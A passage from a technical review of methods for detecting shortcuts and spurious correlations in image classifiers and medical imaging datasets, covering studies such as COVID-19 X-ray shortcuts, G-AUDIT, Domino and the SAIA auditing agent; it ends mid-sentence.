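Chen and colleagues have a partial defence. They define a spurious feature as one that rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased environment, and they combine images from three collections so that the quirks of one don't determine which features count as spurious. This should work for a feature like a website's watermark, but probably not for water, because people photograph ducks on water whichever collection the pictures end up in.

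The rule can also fail in the other direction. Most photographs of whales do not show the tail, but a tail is excellent evidence of a whale. A network that relied on tails could give a high weight to a rare concept, and that concept would count as spurious under the rule. Neither weight nor frequency shows whether a feature should matter to a class. Marks and colleagues got the right answer for nurses because they examined the features and knew that a nurse does not have to be a woman.

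Neuhaus and colleagues use a criterion that handles common shortcuts better: a spurious feature is harmful if it can trigger the label without the object. They test this with real photographs, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. Four ImageNet models labelled such pictures "hummingbird", even when bees were on the feeder and "bee" was an available label. The same test would work for a lake without birds, however often lakes and waterbirds occur together. It would miss a shortcut that changes the label only when a bird is present.

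### False alarms on construction sites

Co-occurrence can also mislead a model when everything in the picture is relevant. An excavator can hit a worker only if both are present, but both also appear in many safe scenes. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) asked two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether a worker was close enough to an excavator to be struck. The models had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

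Zhou made 355 pairs of images showing the same worker near the excavator and well away from it, plus a third version of each scene with no worker. Qwen answered "HAZARD" for 84.8% of the near scenes, 76.1% of the far scenes and 11.0% of the scenes without a worker. Moving the worker farther away made little difference. InternVL answered "HAZARD" every time.

To compare the effect of the worker's presence with that of the worker's position, Zhou used the models' scores $m$ for "HAZARD" relative to "SAFE":

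$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average of } m(\text{far}) - m(\text{no worker})}{\text{average of } m(\text{near}) - m(\text{far})}$$

This ratio is 1.48 / 0.62, or about 2.4, for Qwen and 3.26 / 1.03, or about 3.2, for InternVL. Some effect of presence is reasonable, since nobody can be struck in a scene without people. But in Qwen, a worker's presence is usually enough to produce an alarm wherever the worker stands. The result was similar for unedited photographs. Among those showing both a worker and an excavator, Qwen caught 93% of the real violations but cleared only 11% of the safe scenes.

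Co-occurrence explains Qwen's false alarms better than InternVL's. InternVL gave the alarm even after Zhou had removed the worker, so an excavator and a prompt about danger were enough to trigger it. Zhou attributes the errors to associations the models learned in training, which is plausible, but Zhou did not examine their training data in the experiment.

The models' activations contained better information than their answers. A simple classifier trained on Qwen's activations could tell near scenes from far ones with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for Qwen's own score. For InternVL the figures were 0.91 and 0.63. So Qwen's false alarms do not come mainly from a failure to register where the worker is, and Zhou looked for the components that override this information. The changes below are in percentage points:

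| Intervention in Qwen | Far scenes correctly called safe | Near scenes correctly called hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift activations away from a "false alarm" direction | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Ablate heads associated with false alarms | +14.9 | −10.1 |
| Ablate other heads, chosen to avoid those that track distance | −5.6 | +3.9 |
| Ablate neurons (101 tests) | −4.8 to +5.1 | −2.5 to +3.1 |
| Shift activations only when the simple classifier detects a distant worker | +35.8 | −8.2 |

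Zhou compared every intervention with simply requiring a higher score before the model answers "HAZARD". Without changing the network, this achieves the same trade-off as the second row, which could otherwise pass for a partial success. A similar comparison would have been useful for the Waterbirds repair.

Only the last intervention did clearly better than a higher threshold. It raised the share of far scenes that Qwen correctly called safe from 21.7% to 57.5%, while a threshold that caught as many real hazards would have reached 35.5%. But it is not ready for use on a building site, because it depends on the simple classifier, which did no better than guessing on unedited photographs, and it changed none of InternVL's answers.

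Zhou concludes that the tendency to raise false alarms is spread through the network and that removing any single part would not eliminate it. The failed ablations fit this conclusion but do not prove it. As Zhou points out, visual information can reach the answer by more than one route, and a model may switch routes when one is blocked. An ablation that changes nothing may therefore have removed a component the model normally uses.

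## The view that the cause lies in the training data

Some researchers look for the cause of a bias in the training data rather than inside the network, because a network learns whatever predicts the labels in that data. Marks and colleagues repaired a biography classifier by deleting its gender features, but another classifier trained on the same biographies would probably have the same bias. On this view, a causal account of a bias must explain how an attribute such as gender came to predict the label. That requires finding out who collected the data, where it came from and how it was labeled.

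### Causal diagrams of a dataset

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) recommends drawing a diagram of how a dataset was produced, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The image is a cause of the label if digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, but it could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" if the dermatologist judged from the photograph. A network trained on such verdicts learns to imitate dermatologists, including their mistakes.

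Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, use these diagrams to classify biases. A disease $Z$ produces visible signs $X_Z$ in the image and leads to a label $Y$. The patient's group $A$, which could be a race, a sex or a hospital, leaves other traces $X_A$ in the same image. The dataset is free of bias if those traces add nothing to what the signs of disease already reveal about the label:

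$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A, S) = P(Y \mid X_Z, S)$$

Here $S$ means that the patient was included in the dataset. The equation can fail if anything connects the group to the disease, its signs or the labelling. The traces would then be useful even to a network that makes no mistakes on its training data.

| What differs between groups | Diagram | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | $A \to Z$ | Unequal access to dermatology clinics changes how common cancer is among each racial group's photographs | Collect more data or resample |
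| Presentation | $A \to X_Z$ | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease | Collect better data; no general repair is known |
| Labelling | $A \to Y$ | Software that takes labels from radiology reports handles English better than Spanish | Relabel everything by one standard |

The remedies are not interchangeable. Suppose that in a collection of skin photographs, 30% of the lesions from hospital A are labeled "melanoma", compared with 10% of those from hospital B. If hospital A receives more of the difficult cases, the labels are right and only the proportions are unusual. Resampling the photographs until both hospitals have the same proportion of melanomas would stop a network from treating hospital A's camera as evidence of cancer.

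But perhaps the true melanoma rate is 30% at both hospitals, and hospital B's doctors miss two thirds of their cases. Of every 100 lesions there, 10 are labelled "melanoma", and 20 of the 90 labelled "benign" are really melanomas. Resampling could equalize the two hospitals' labelled melanoma rates, but 22% of hospital B's "benign" lesions would still be melanomas, and the network would learn to miss them too unless someone relabelled the pictures.

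A third possibility is that hospital A's patients are older and really do have more melanoma. Resampling would then discard useful information. Jones and colleagues give the similar example of age and Alzheimer's disease, where forcing a network to ignore age would make its predictions worse. They suggest imagining an unbiased setting where the model might be used, and asking whether the link between group and label would still hold. If not, the link is probably unfair.

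An auditor can't tell which of these explanations is true from the photographs and labels alone. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of fair and unfair examples that have the same causal structure, and they argue that every method for reducing bias relies on causal and ethical assumptions, stated or not. This seems right, but an auditor can often get more data. Biopsies of a few dozen "benign" lesions from hospital B, for example, would quickly show whether its labels were the problem.

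### How selection can create a shortcut

A dataset can also contain a shortcut that does not exist among patients. Doctors usually biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so, as Castro and colleagues point out, a dataset with biopsy results does not represent moles in general. The problem is worse when both the image and the diagnosis affect which cases are included.

For example, suppose a clinic has photographs of 1,000 lesions, and a fifth of them include a ruler, whatever the diagnosis. A curator keeps every melanoma because melanomas are rare, every picture with a ruler because it shows the size of the lesion, and one in ten of the rest:

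| | Melanoma | Benign | Share that are melanoma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All photographs, with ruler | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| All photographs, no ruler | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Curated collection, with ruler | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Curated collection, no ruler | 80 | 72 | 53% |

Although rulers have nothing to do with cancer in the clinic, a missing ruler is strong evidence of it in the collection, so a network could improve its accuracy by checking for rulers. Balancing the numbers of melanomas and benign lesions would not help, because rulers would still be much more common among the benign ones. Counting each of the 72 benign pictures without rulers ten times would solve the problem completely, but only someone who knew the curator's rule would know to do that. Castro and colleagues therefore recommend reconstructing the full history of a dataset before training anything on it.

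### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that many of these teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

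DeGrave, who later led the edited-image audit of five skin-cancer classifiers, built a similar dataset with his colleagues. It combined 408 positive X-rays, which others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Networks trained on it did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

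Networks trained on the Valencia data also did well on that data and badly on the American dataset, even though the 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative Valencia images came from the same region. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from a wider range of hospitals, in a different period, so the shared region made the dataset look safer than it was.

Performance can fall on outside data for other reasons, and the researchers tested some of them. Simpler networks did no better. Counting a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it did not help either. This change made the label more like the one in the first dataset, where images from publications probably showed obvious disease.

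To find out which differences the networks used, the team made attribution maps and trained a GAN to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The GAN altered the lungs and often the markers and borders too.

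The researchers then edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image, each image's prediction shifted toward that of the image its new marker came from, and it shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Patients had been positioned differently in the different data sources, for reasons unrelated to the disease.

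DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance did not carry over to other hospitals, and some of the rest depended on positioning, which differed in a similar way in both datasets. This is a reasonable estimate but not a measurement, because the edits show that certain cues mattered but not how much of the accuracy each accounts for. Their university's Allen School (2021) went further and announced that the models had ignored clinically significant indicators. The evidence doesn't support that, since some maps highlighted the lungs.

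Combining the data this way also limits the possible repairs. One popular approach trains a network to ignore which source an image came from, but here the source and the diagnosis coincide, so the network would have to ignore COVID-19 too. Testing at another hospital can also miss some shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either dataset, so if COVID-19 were more common among men in both, the test would not reveal a shortcut based on sex.

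A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, checked COVID-19 datasets directly, using networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public dataset put together by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither. This result is encouraging for careful curation, but a dataset that passes these checks could still contain a shortcut for which nobody has trained a detector.

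### Scoring a dataset's attributes

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks the attributes in a dataset by how likely they are to become shortcuts. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, reason that an attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label (*utility*) and a network can recognise it in the image (*detectability*).

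Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute. In the curated collection of skin lesions above, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.86 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Knowing whether there is a ruler reduces it to 0.70 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.16 bits, about a fifth of the original uncertainty. Among all 1,000 photographs, its utility is zero. G-AUDIT rescales these figures and corrects them for chance.

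Detectability is harder to measure, because a network can seem to recognise an attribute that is not in the image. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, a forerunner of G-AUDIT. They recorded a made-up tag for some images, more often for malignant lesions than for benign ones, without changing the images themselves. Networks still predicted the tag better than chance by recognising malignant lesions. When the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the apparent detectability disappeared.

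For a diagnosis that causes the appearance of the image, G-AUDIT therefore works as follows:

1. Calculate each attribute's utility from the labels and the dataset's records.
2. Train networks to predict the attribute from the images, with one set of networks for benign lesions and another for malignant ones. Rotate the training images so that every image gets a prediction from a network that has not seen it.
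3. Measure the mutual information between the predictions and the true attribute. This is the detectability.
4. Give priority to attributes that score high on both measures, and ask an expert whether each is a legitimate sign of disease.

If the image causes the label instead, the second step does not separate the images by label, because separating them could create a false association, as the curator's choices did with the rulers.

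Drenkow and colleagues applied this to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, leaving out any with missing records:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

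The year and size of an image have nothing to do with cancer, but they may indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The researchers had resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the networks must have recognised the original size from traces that survived the resizing. An audit of only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three most worrying attributes.

The utilities look tiny, so the researchers estimated how much harm they could do. They added an artificial mark to images, set its utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark's link to the diagnosis was reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. Such a loss would be serious in a clinic, but this is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and few real hospitals would have data in which the correlation was so neatly reversed.

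This audit did not include rulers, but Pavlak and colleagues included them when they examined HAM10000, an older collection from two sites, because other researchers had recorded which of its images contained one. After setting aside age, sex and body part as medically relevant, they ranked the data source as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings. Skin type had no utility in ISIC 2019, so the risk is specific to each collection.

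A utility of zero for skin colour does not rule out racial bias. Utility measures whether an attribute predicts the label, but a classifier can do worse on dark skin because it was trained on too few images of it. An attribute with no utility by itself can also be informative in combination with others. If rulers accompanied melanomas at one clinic and benign lesions at another, their overall utility could be zero, but a network that recognised the clinic could still use them.

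Drenkow and colleagues found a less obvious way for a racial disparity to arise when models detect language in medical notes that stigmatises patients, such as wording that casts doubt on what they say. For two of the three kinds of language they studied, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, so a model that relied only on specialty could still treat patients differently by race and sex.

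### From available shortcuts to the ones a model takes

An audit of the data shows which shortcuts are available, and networks often use them. Pavlak and colleagues tested this by adding artificial flaws, such as image compression, to skin photographs. Their method detected 32 of the 36 combinations they tried of flaw and strength of association with cancer. The four it missed involved compression too slight to affect the classifiers. Among flaws equally associated with cancer, the more detectable ones generally did more damage.

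Even so, the data alone does not determine what a model learns. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same horse photographs, and only one relied on the copyright tag. An audit of the photographs would have given the tag the same score for both models, so the score would have been wrong for at least one of them.

Drenkow and colleagues also trained a network to diagnose the skin lesions and tested whether the attributes could be recovered from its internal features. The year could be recovered almost fully but, as with race in chest X-rays, this does not show that the diagnosis depended on it.

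A test from Reimers and colleagues connects the audit to the model's predictions. Pavlak and colleagues describe such conditional-dependence tests as the closest work to their own, except that they examine trained networks instead of datasets. The test asks whether the attribute $A$ and the model's output $\hat{Y}$ are independent once one knows the true label:

$$\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y$$

The formula has to include the true label because, if rulers are more common beside melanomas, even a perfect classifier will return "melanoma" more often for pictures with rulers. But it would never return "melanoma" for a benign lesion, with or without a ruler. If a real classifier returns "melanoma" for 20% of benign lesions with rulers and 5% of those without, the diagnosis cannot account for the difference, and the classifier may be using the ruler.

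The test needs only ordinary images, a record of the attribute and the model's outputs, so an auditor could run it for every attribute near the top of G-AUDIT's ranking. But it checks the same condition as equalized odds, so confounding can distort its results, as it can distort a table of error rates. If doctors put rulers beside large lesions more often than beside small ones, a classifier that used size and ignored rulers would fail the test for rulers.

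An auditor could compare lesions of similar size with and without rulers, if someone had recorded the sizes and nothing else correlated with the rulers. Otherwise, the auditor would need to use the method DeGrave and colleagues used for the laterality markers, removing the ruler from some photographs, adding it to others, and running the classifier again.

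## Can any method find a bias nobody suspected?

An auditor has to suspect rulers before removing them from photographs. Researchers have sometimes found biases they were not looking for, such as the copyright tag on horse photographs and the eyeliner found with StylEx. But these cases don't show how reliable a method is, because researchers publish the biases they find and nobody can list the ones they missed. Measuring reliability requires models with biases that the experimenter knows about but the investigator doesn't.

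### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They wanted to know whether explanations would help her discover this. One of them, Been Kim, was also the first author of the paper that introduced TCAV, so the criticism came from within the field.

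They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis in the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In the training pictures for one class only, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They then checked that each network had taken the bait by computing a *spurious score*:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

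Here $x$ is a picture without the signal $c$, $x + c$ is the same picture with the signal added, $f$ gives the network's label, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. If adding the tag to 100 hand X-rays from other age groups makes the network label 90 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Because the score comes from intervening on a named attribute, it is a trustworthy standard for judging the explanations.

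They tested four kinds of attribution map, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affected the network's error on a given picture. Three measures compare the explanations:

- **Known signal.** When a picture contains the tag, how closely does the biased network's explanation match an ideal one that highlights only the tag?
- **Cause for concern.** On ordinary pictures without the tag, how similar are the explanations for a biased network and a normal one? If they look alike, an investigator who has only ordinary pictures gets no warning.
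- **False alarm.** On pictures with the tag, how similar are the explanations for a normal network and a biased one? A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for the tag.

For maps, similarity means the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, and Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the similarity to the ideal tag map, first for networks that relied on the tag and then for networks that ignored it:

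| Map | Hand: relied / ignored | Knee: relied / ignored | Dogs: relied / ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, so the maps did highlight it, but the range was nearly as high, 0.41 to 0.81, for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. Part of this similarity may come from large areas that are blank in both maps, but those areas would raise the scores for both kinds of network, and the gap between the scores is often tiny. An engineer who saw a bright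 tag on one of these maps would have little reason to conclude that the network depended on it.

The maps hardly showed the blur. Even for networks that relied on it, the similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

The cause-for-concern measure is harder to interpret. For the three methods other than guided backpropagation, the maps from biased and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 on ordinary pictures in the tag experiment. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user to the bias, but this similarity is weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. Maps from two normal networks may differ just as much, so their similarity would be a useful baseline. The engineer has only one network, so she couldn't compare maps between networks anyway.

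TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but not the blur. It was less prone to false alarms. Its scores for other concepts, such as the bones that radiologists check in a hand, did not differ significantly between biased and normal networks, so testing the wrong concepts did not help identify the right one. Influence functions worked only if the investigator chose a picture with a tag and then noticed that the top-ranked training images had tags too.

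Extracting concepts automatically might avoid having to guess the bias in advance. Adebayo and colleagues tried one such method, ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. The segmentation worked for the tag in only a quarter of the pictures they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Similarity scores may not reflect what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge the dog classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

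| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: biased model | Warning: normal model | Warning: biased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led participants without a warning to reject the biased model. Among those with a warning, only TCAV did.

The paper concludes that none of the methods was effective without a warning, which is a little harsh. Participants with no explanation gave both models a 4. SmoothGrad and TCAV did make participants more doubtful of the biased model, which they rated 3 while still giving the normal one a 4. Influence functions lowered both ratings, which looks more like general distrust. Still, a 3 would probably not stop a hospital from using a defective network.

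Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the subject. Experienced auditors might do better, especially if they could examine as many pictures as they liked.

### Can a trained classifier read the explanations better?

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the 2022 measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different kinds of explanation. In one of their tests, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images have a similarity close to zero, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the images and settings.

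Cardozo and colleagues replace the human investigator with a second network:

1. Train 100 biased and 100 unbiased models on the same task, each from different random starting weights.
2. Produce explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
3. Test this classifier on explanations from the other 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 50%.

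The idea comes from information theory. If $P_b$ and $P_u$ are the distributions of explanations from biased and unbiased models, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_b, P_u)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. It is 0 if the two kinds of explanation are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers rarely come close enough to the minimum for the loss to be a good estimate, which is why the score uses accuracy instead.

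The models classified simple shapes from two artificial datasets. The planted signal was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or faint noise over the whole picture:

| Dataset and explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat shapes: Integrated Gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Flat shapes: influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Flat shapes: extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
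| 3D shapes: Integrated Gradients | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3D shapes: influential training images | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3D shapes: extracted concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

All of these are better than guessing. For the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of pictures that had no planted signal and belonged to classes unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person. So explanations can contain a lot of information about a bias that people can't perceive.

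This answers a question about information, but it would not help the engineer with the knee X-rays. To train the classifier, she would need dozens of networks that she knew relied on the hospital's tag and dozens that she knew did not. To make those, she would already have to suspect the tag, and she could then test the original network directly by adding a tag to a few X-rays.

She might get a rough substitute by training networks on another hospital's data. But those would also differ from hers in the mix of patients, the X-ray machine and many other ways, and a classifier could pick up any of these differences. A more promising approach would be to train the classifier on networks with many different planted biases, then test it on a kind of bias left out of training. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each signal, so their results don't show whether one that detects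 reliance on squares would also detect reliance on stripes.

### From errors to words

Another approach looks for something in common among the pictures a model gets wrong. It needs no map and no access to the model's internals. For example, networks that detect a collapsed lung may rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and so miss patients who have not yet been treated. The absence of a drain is hard to identify as the common feature because nobody has labelled the X-rays for it.

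Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for such groups, which they call slices, in three steps:

1. **Embed.** Run every picture through CLIP, or a medical equivalent, to get its position $z$ in a space shared with text.
2. **Slice.** Divide the pictures into groups that are alike in appearance, in true label $y$ and in predicted label $\hat{y}$.
3. **Describe.** Average the positions of the pictures in a group, subtract the average for its most common class, and choose the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands.

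The second step fits a mixture model by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is membership of group $j$. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on grouping the same kind of error together, and a smaller one on grouping pictures that look alike.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, the first phrase it chose was the right name or a synonym for about 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on why the model did badly on them.

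These results are respectable for a search without hints, but Domino misses nearly two thirds of the groups. On the groups most relevant to bias, where the model fails because an attribute correlates with the label, a crude baseline that sorts pictures by true and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security, and that CLIP's own biases may make some groups harder to find.

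Domino chooses from a list of phrases prepared in advance. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, avoid this with a method called Bias-to-Text. A captioning model describes every picture of a class that the classifier got wrong, and a standard algorithm extracts the common keywords. CLIP then scores each keyword $a$ by how much better it matches the wrong pictures than the right ones:

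$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

For waterbirds that a classifier got wrong, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" scored −0.09, because "bird" fits the correctly classified pictures just as well. On ImageNet, the method produced the keyword "flower" for ants that CLIP had labelled as bees. CLIP may be using the flower as a shortcut, since bees probably appear on flowers more often than ants do. Comparing CLIP's labels for the same ant on a flower and on bare ground would test this.

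Keywords can at least identify the right pictures. When the researchers used them to sort faces into groups and retrained a hair-colour classifier to do well on every group, its accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, compared with 90.0% using the true group labels. But a keyword may also reflect wrong labels. "Bee" came up for pictures labelled "fly" because some of them showed bees.

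A less obvious weakness of Bias-to-Text is that it can miss a shortcut when captions don't mention the shortcut's absence. Its keywords describe the pictures that the shortcut fails on, so they name the opposite of the attribute that the classifier uses. A classifier that associates blond hair with women makes mistakes on blond men, and the method finds the keyword "man" because captions mention men. If a classifier relies on a copyright tag to recognise horses, its mistakes will tend to be horses without a tag, and no captioning model describes a photograph as "a horse with no copyright tag". The missing chest drain poses the same problem.

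The captioning model may also fail on unusual images. Kim, Mo and colleagues expect this for medical and satellite images, since most captioning models are trained on data from the web. *ViG-Bias* (2024), a later extension, first uses a visual explanation to focus the captions on the features behind the error, with the aim of making them more relevant. The paper describes this as a step that can be added before Bias-to-Text without changing the rest of the method.

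Any method that starts from errors needs a test set in which the shortcut fails. With the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied, Domino would have had few errors to group until someone collected X-rays from another region.

### Asking crowd workers what the map shows

People can also supply the concept names. In *CHIME* (2022), Biswas, Corti and colleagues paid crowd workers to name the objects, colours and shapes in the parts of a picture that SmoothGrad highlighted. The 58 workers who finished the task wrote 565 annotations for 275 images. They could propose an attribute that nobody on the research team had considered, which a fixed list of concepts does not allow.

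The annotations then go into a causal graph. One version uses templates, which assume that an object affects the label both directly and through its colour and shape. A regression based on the graph estimates how much each attribute affects the model's output.

To test this, Biswas and colleagues trained networks on images of kitchen utensils, with a different background colour for each class. For one network, the five strongest concepts correctly included black for dinner cutlery and yellow for teaspoons. But for fish slices, whose background was green, they included blue and gold instead, and green appeared among the concepts for teaspoons.

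In the next step, which Biswas and colleagues call an intervention, they change the attribute's value in the fitted graph, not in a photograph. The result therefore depends on the graph, and if the templates leave out a confounder, the estimate can be as misleading as an ordinary correlation. If CHIME ranks concepts correctly, a model should be more accurate on pictures with the highest-ranked concepts than on pictures with the lowest-ranked ones. When Biswas and colleagues checked this, it held in only about 38% to 57% of cases on average, depending on the network and how they built the graph.

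### An agent that runs its own experiments

CHIME's two halves, proposing an attribute and testing it, are also the parts of an experiment. In October 2025, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave both to a language model that can look at images and write code. Their agent, SAIA, receives a classifier and a target, such as "teddy bear", and works as follows:

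1. **Hypothesis.** It looks at the real photographs that get the highest scores and lists attributes the classifier might prefer.
2. **Experiment.** It generates new images and edits existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and records the scores. It revises its list until it reaches a conclusion.
3. **Self-test.** A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty include the target. An image generator draws them and the classifier scores them.
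4. **Revision.** If the scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The self-test showed that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

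Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, including reliance on colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute, and lowers the detector's score if the attribute is missing, so the reliance is built in rather than learned in training. For example, a "bird" model might give its full score only to birds on a beach.

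The main comparison was with MAIA, an earlier agent that runs experiments but does not test its own conclusion. Li and colleagues gave both agents the same tools and language model. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better, and they improved over successive rounds. This measure somewhat favours SAIA, because it closely resembles the self-test that SAIA repeatedly tries to pass. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth. When reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's description over those of MAIA and two other alternatives 59% to 62% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% that would indicate a tie.

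The difference was larger for ten models that each relied on two attributes:

| Full score requires | SAIA found both | SAIA found one | MAIA found both | MAIA found one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both attributes ("and") | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Either attribute ("or") | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% |

Each row had only five models, so 80% means four models and 20% means one. The "or" cases are hard because either attribute is enough, so removing one from an image may not change the score. An agent may also stop after finding one attribute. When a model preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that the model preferred traditional park benches in natural settings.

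This weakness matters because real networks often have several shortcuts that can substitute for one another. An audit of the COVID-19 networks that stopped after finding the laterality markers would have missed another shortcut, the position of the collarbones.

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom, and that YOLOv8, which they used to detect objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. They compared real photographs with and without these attributes:

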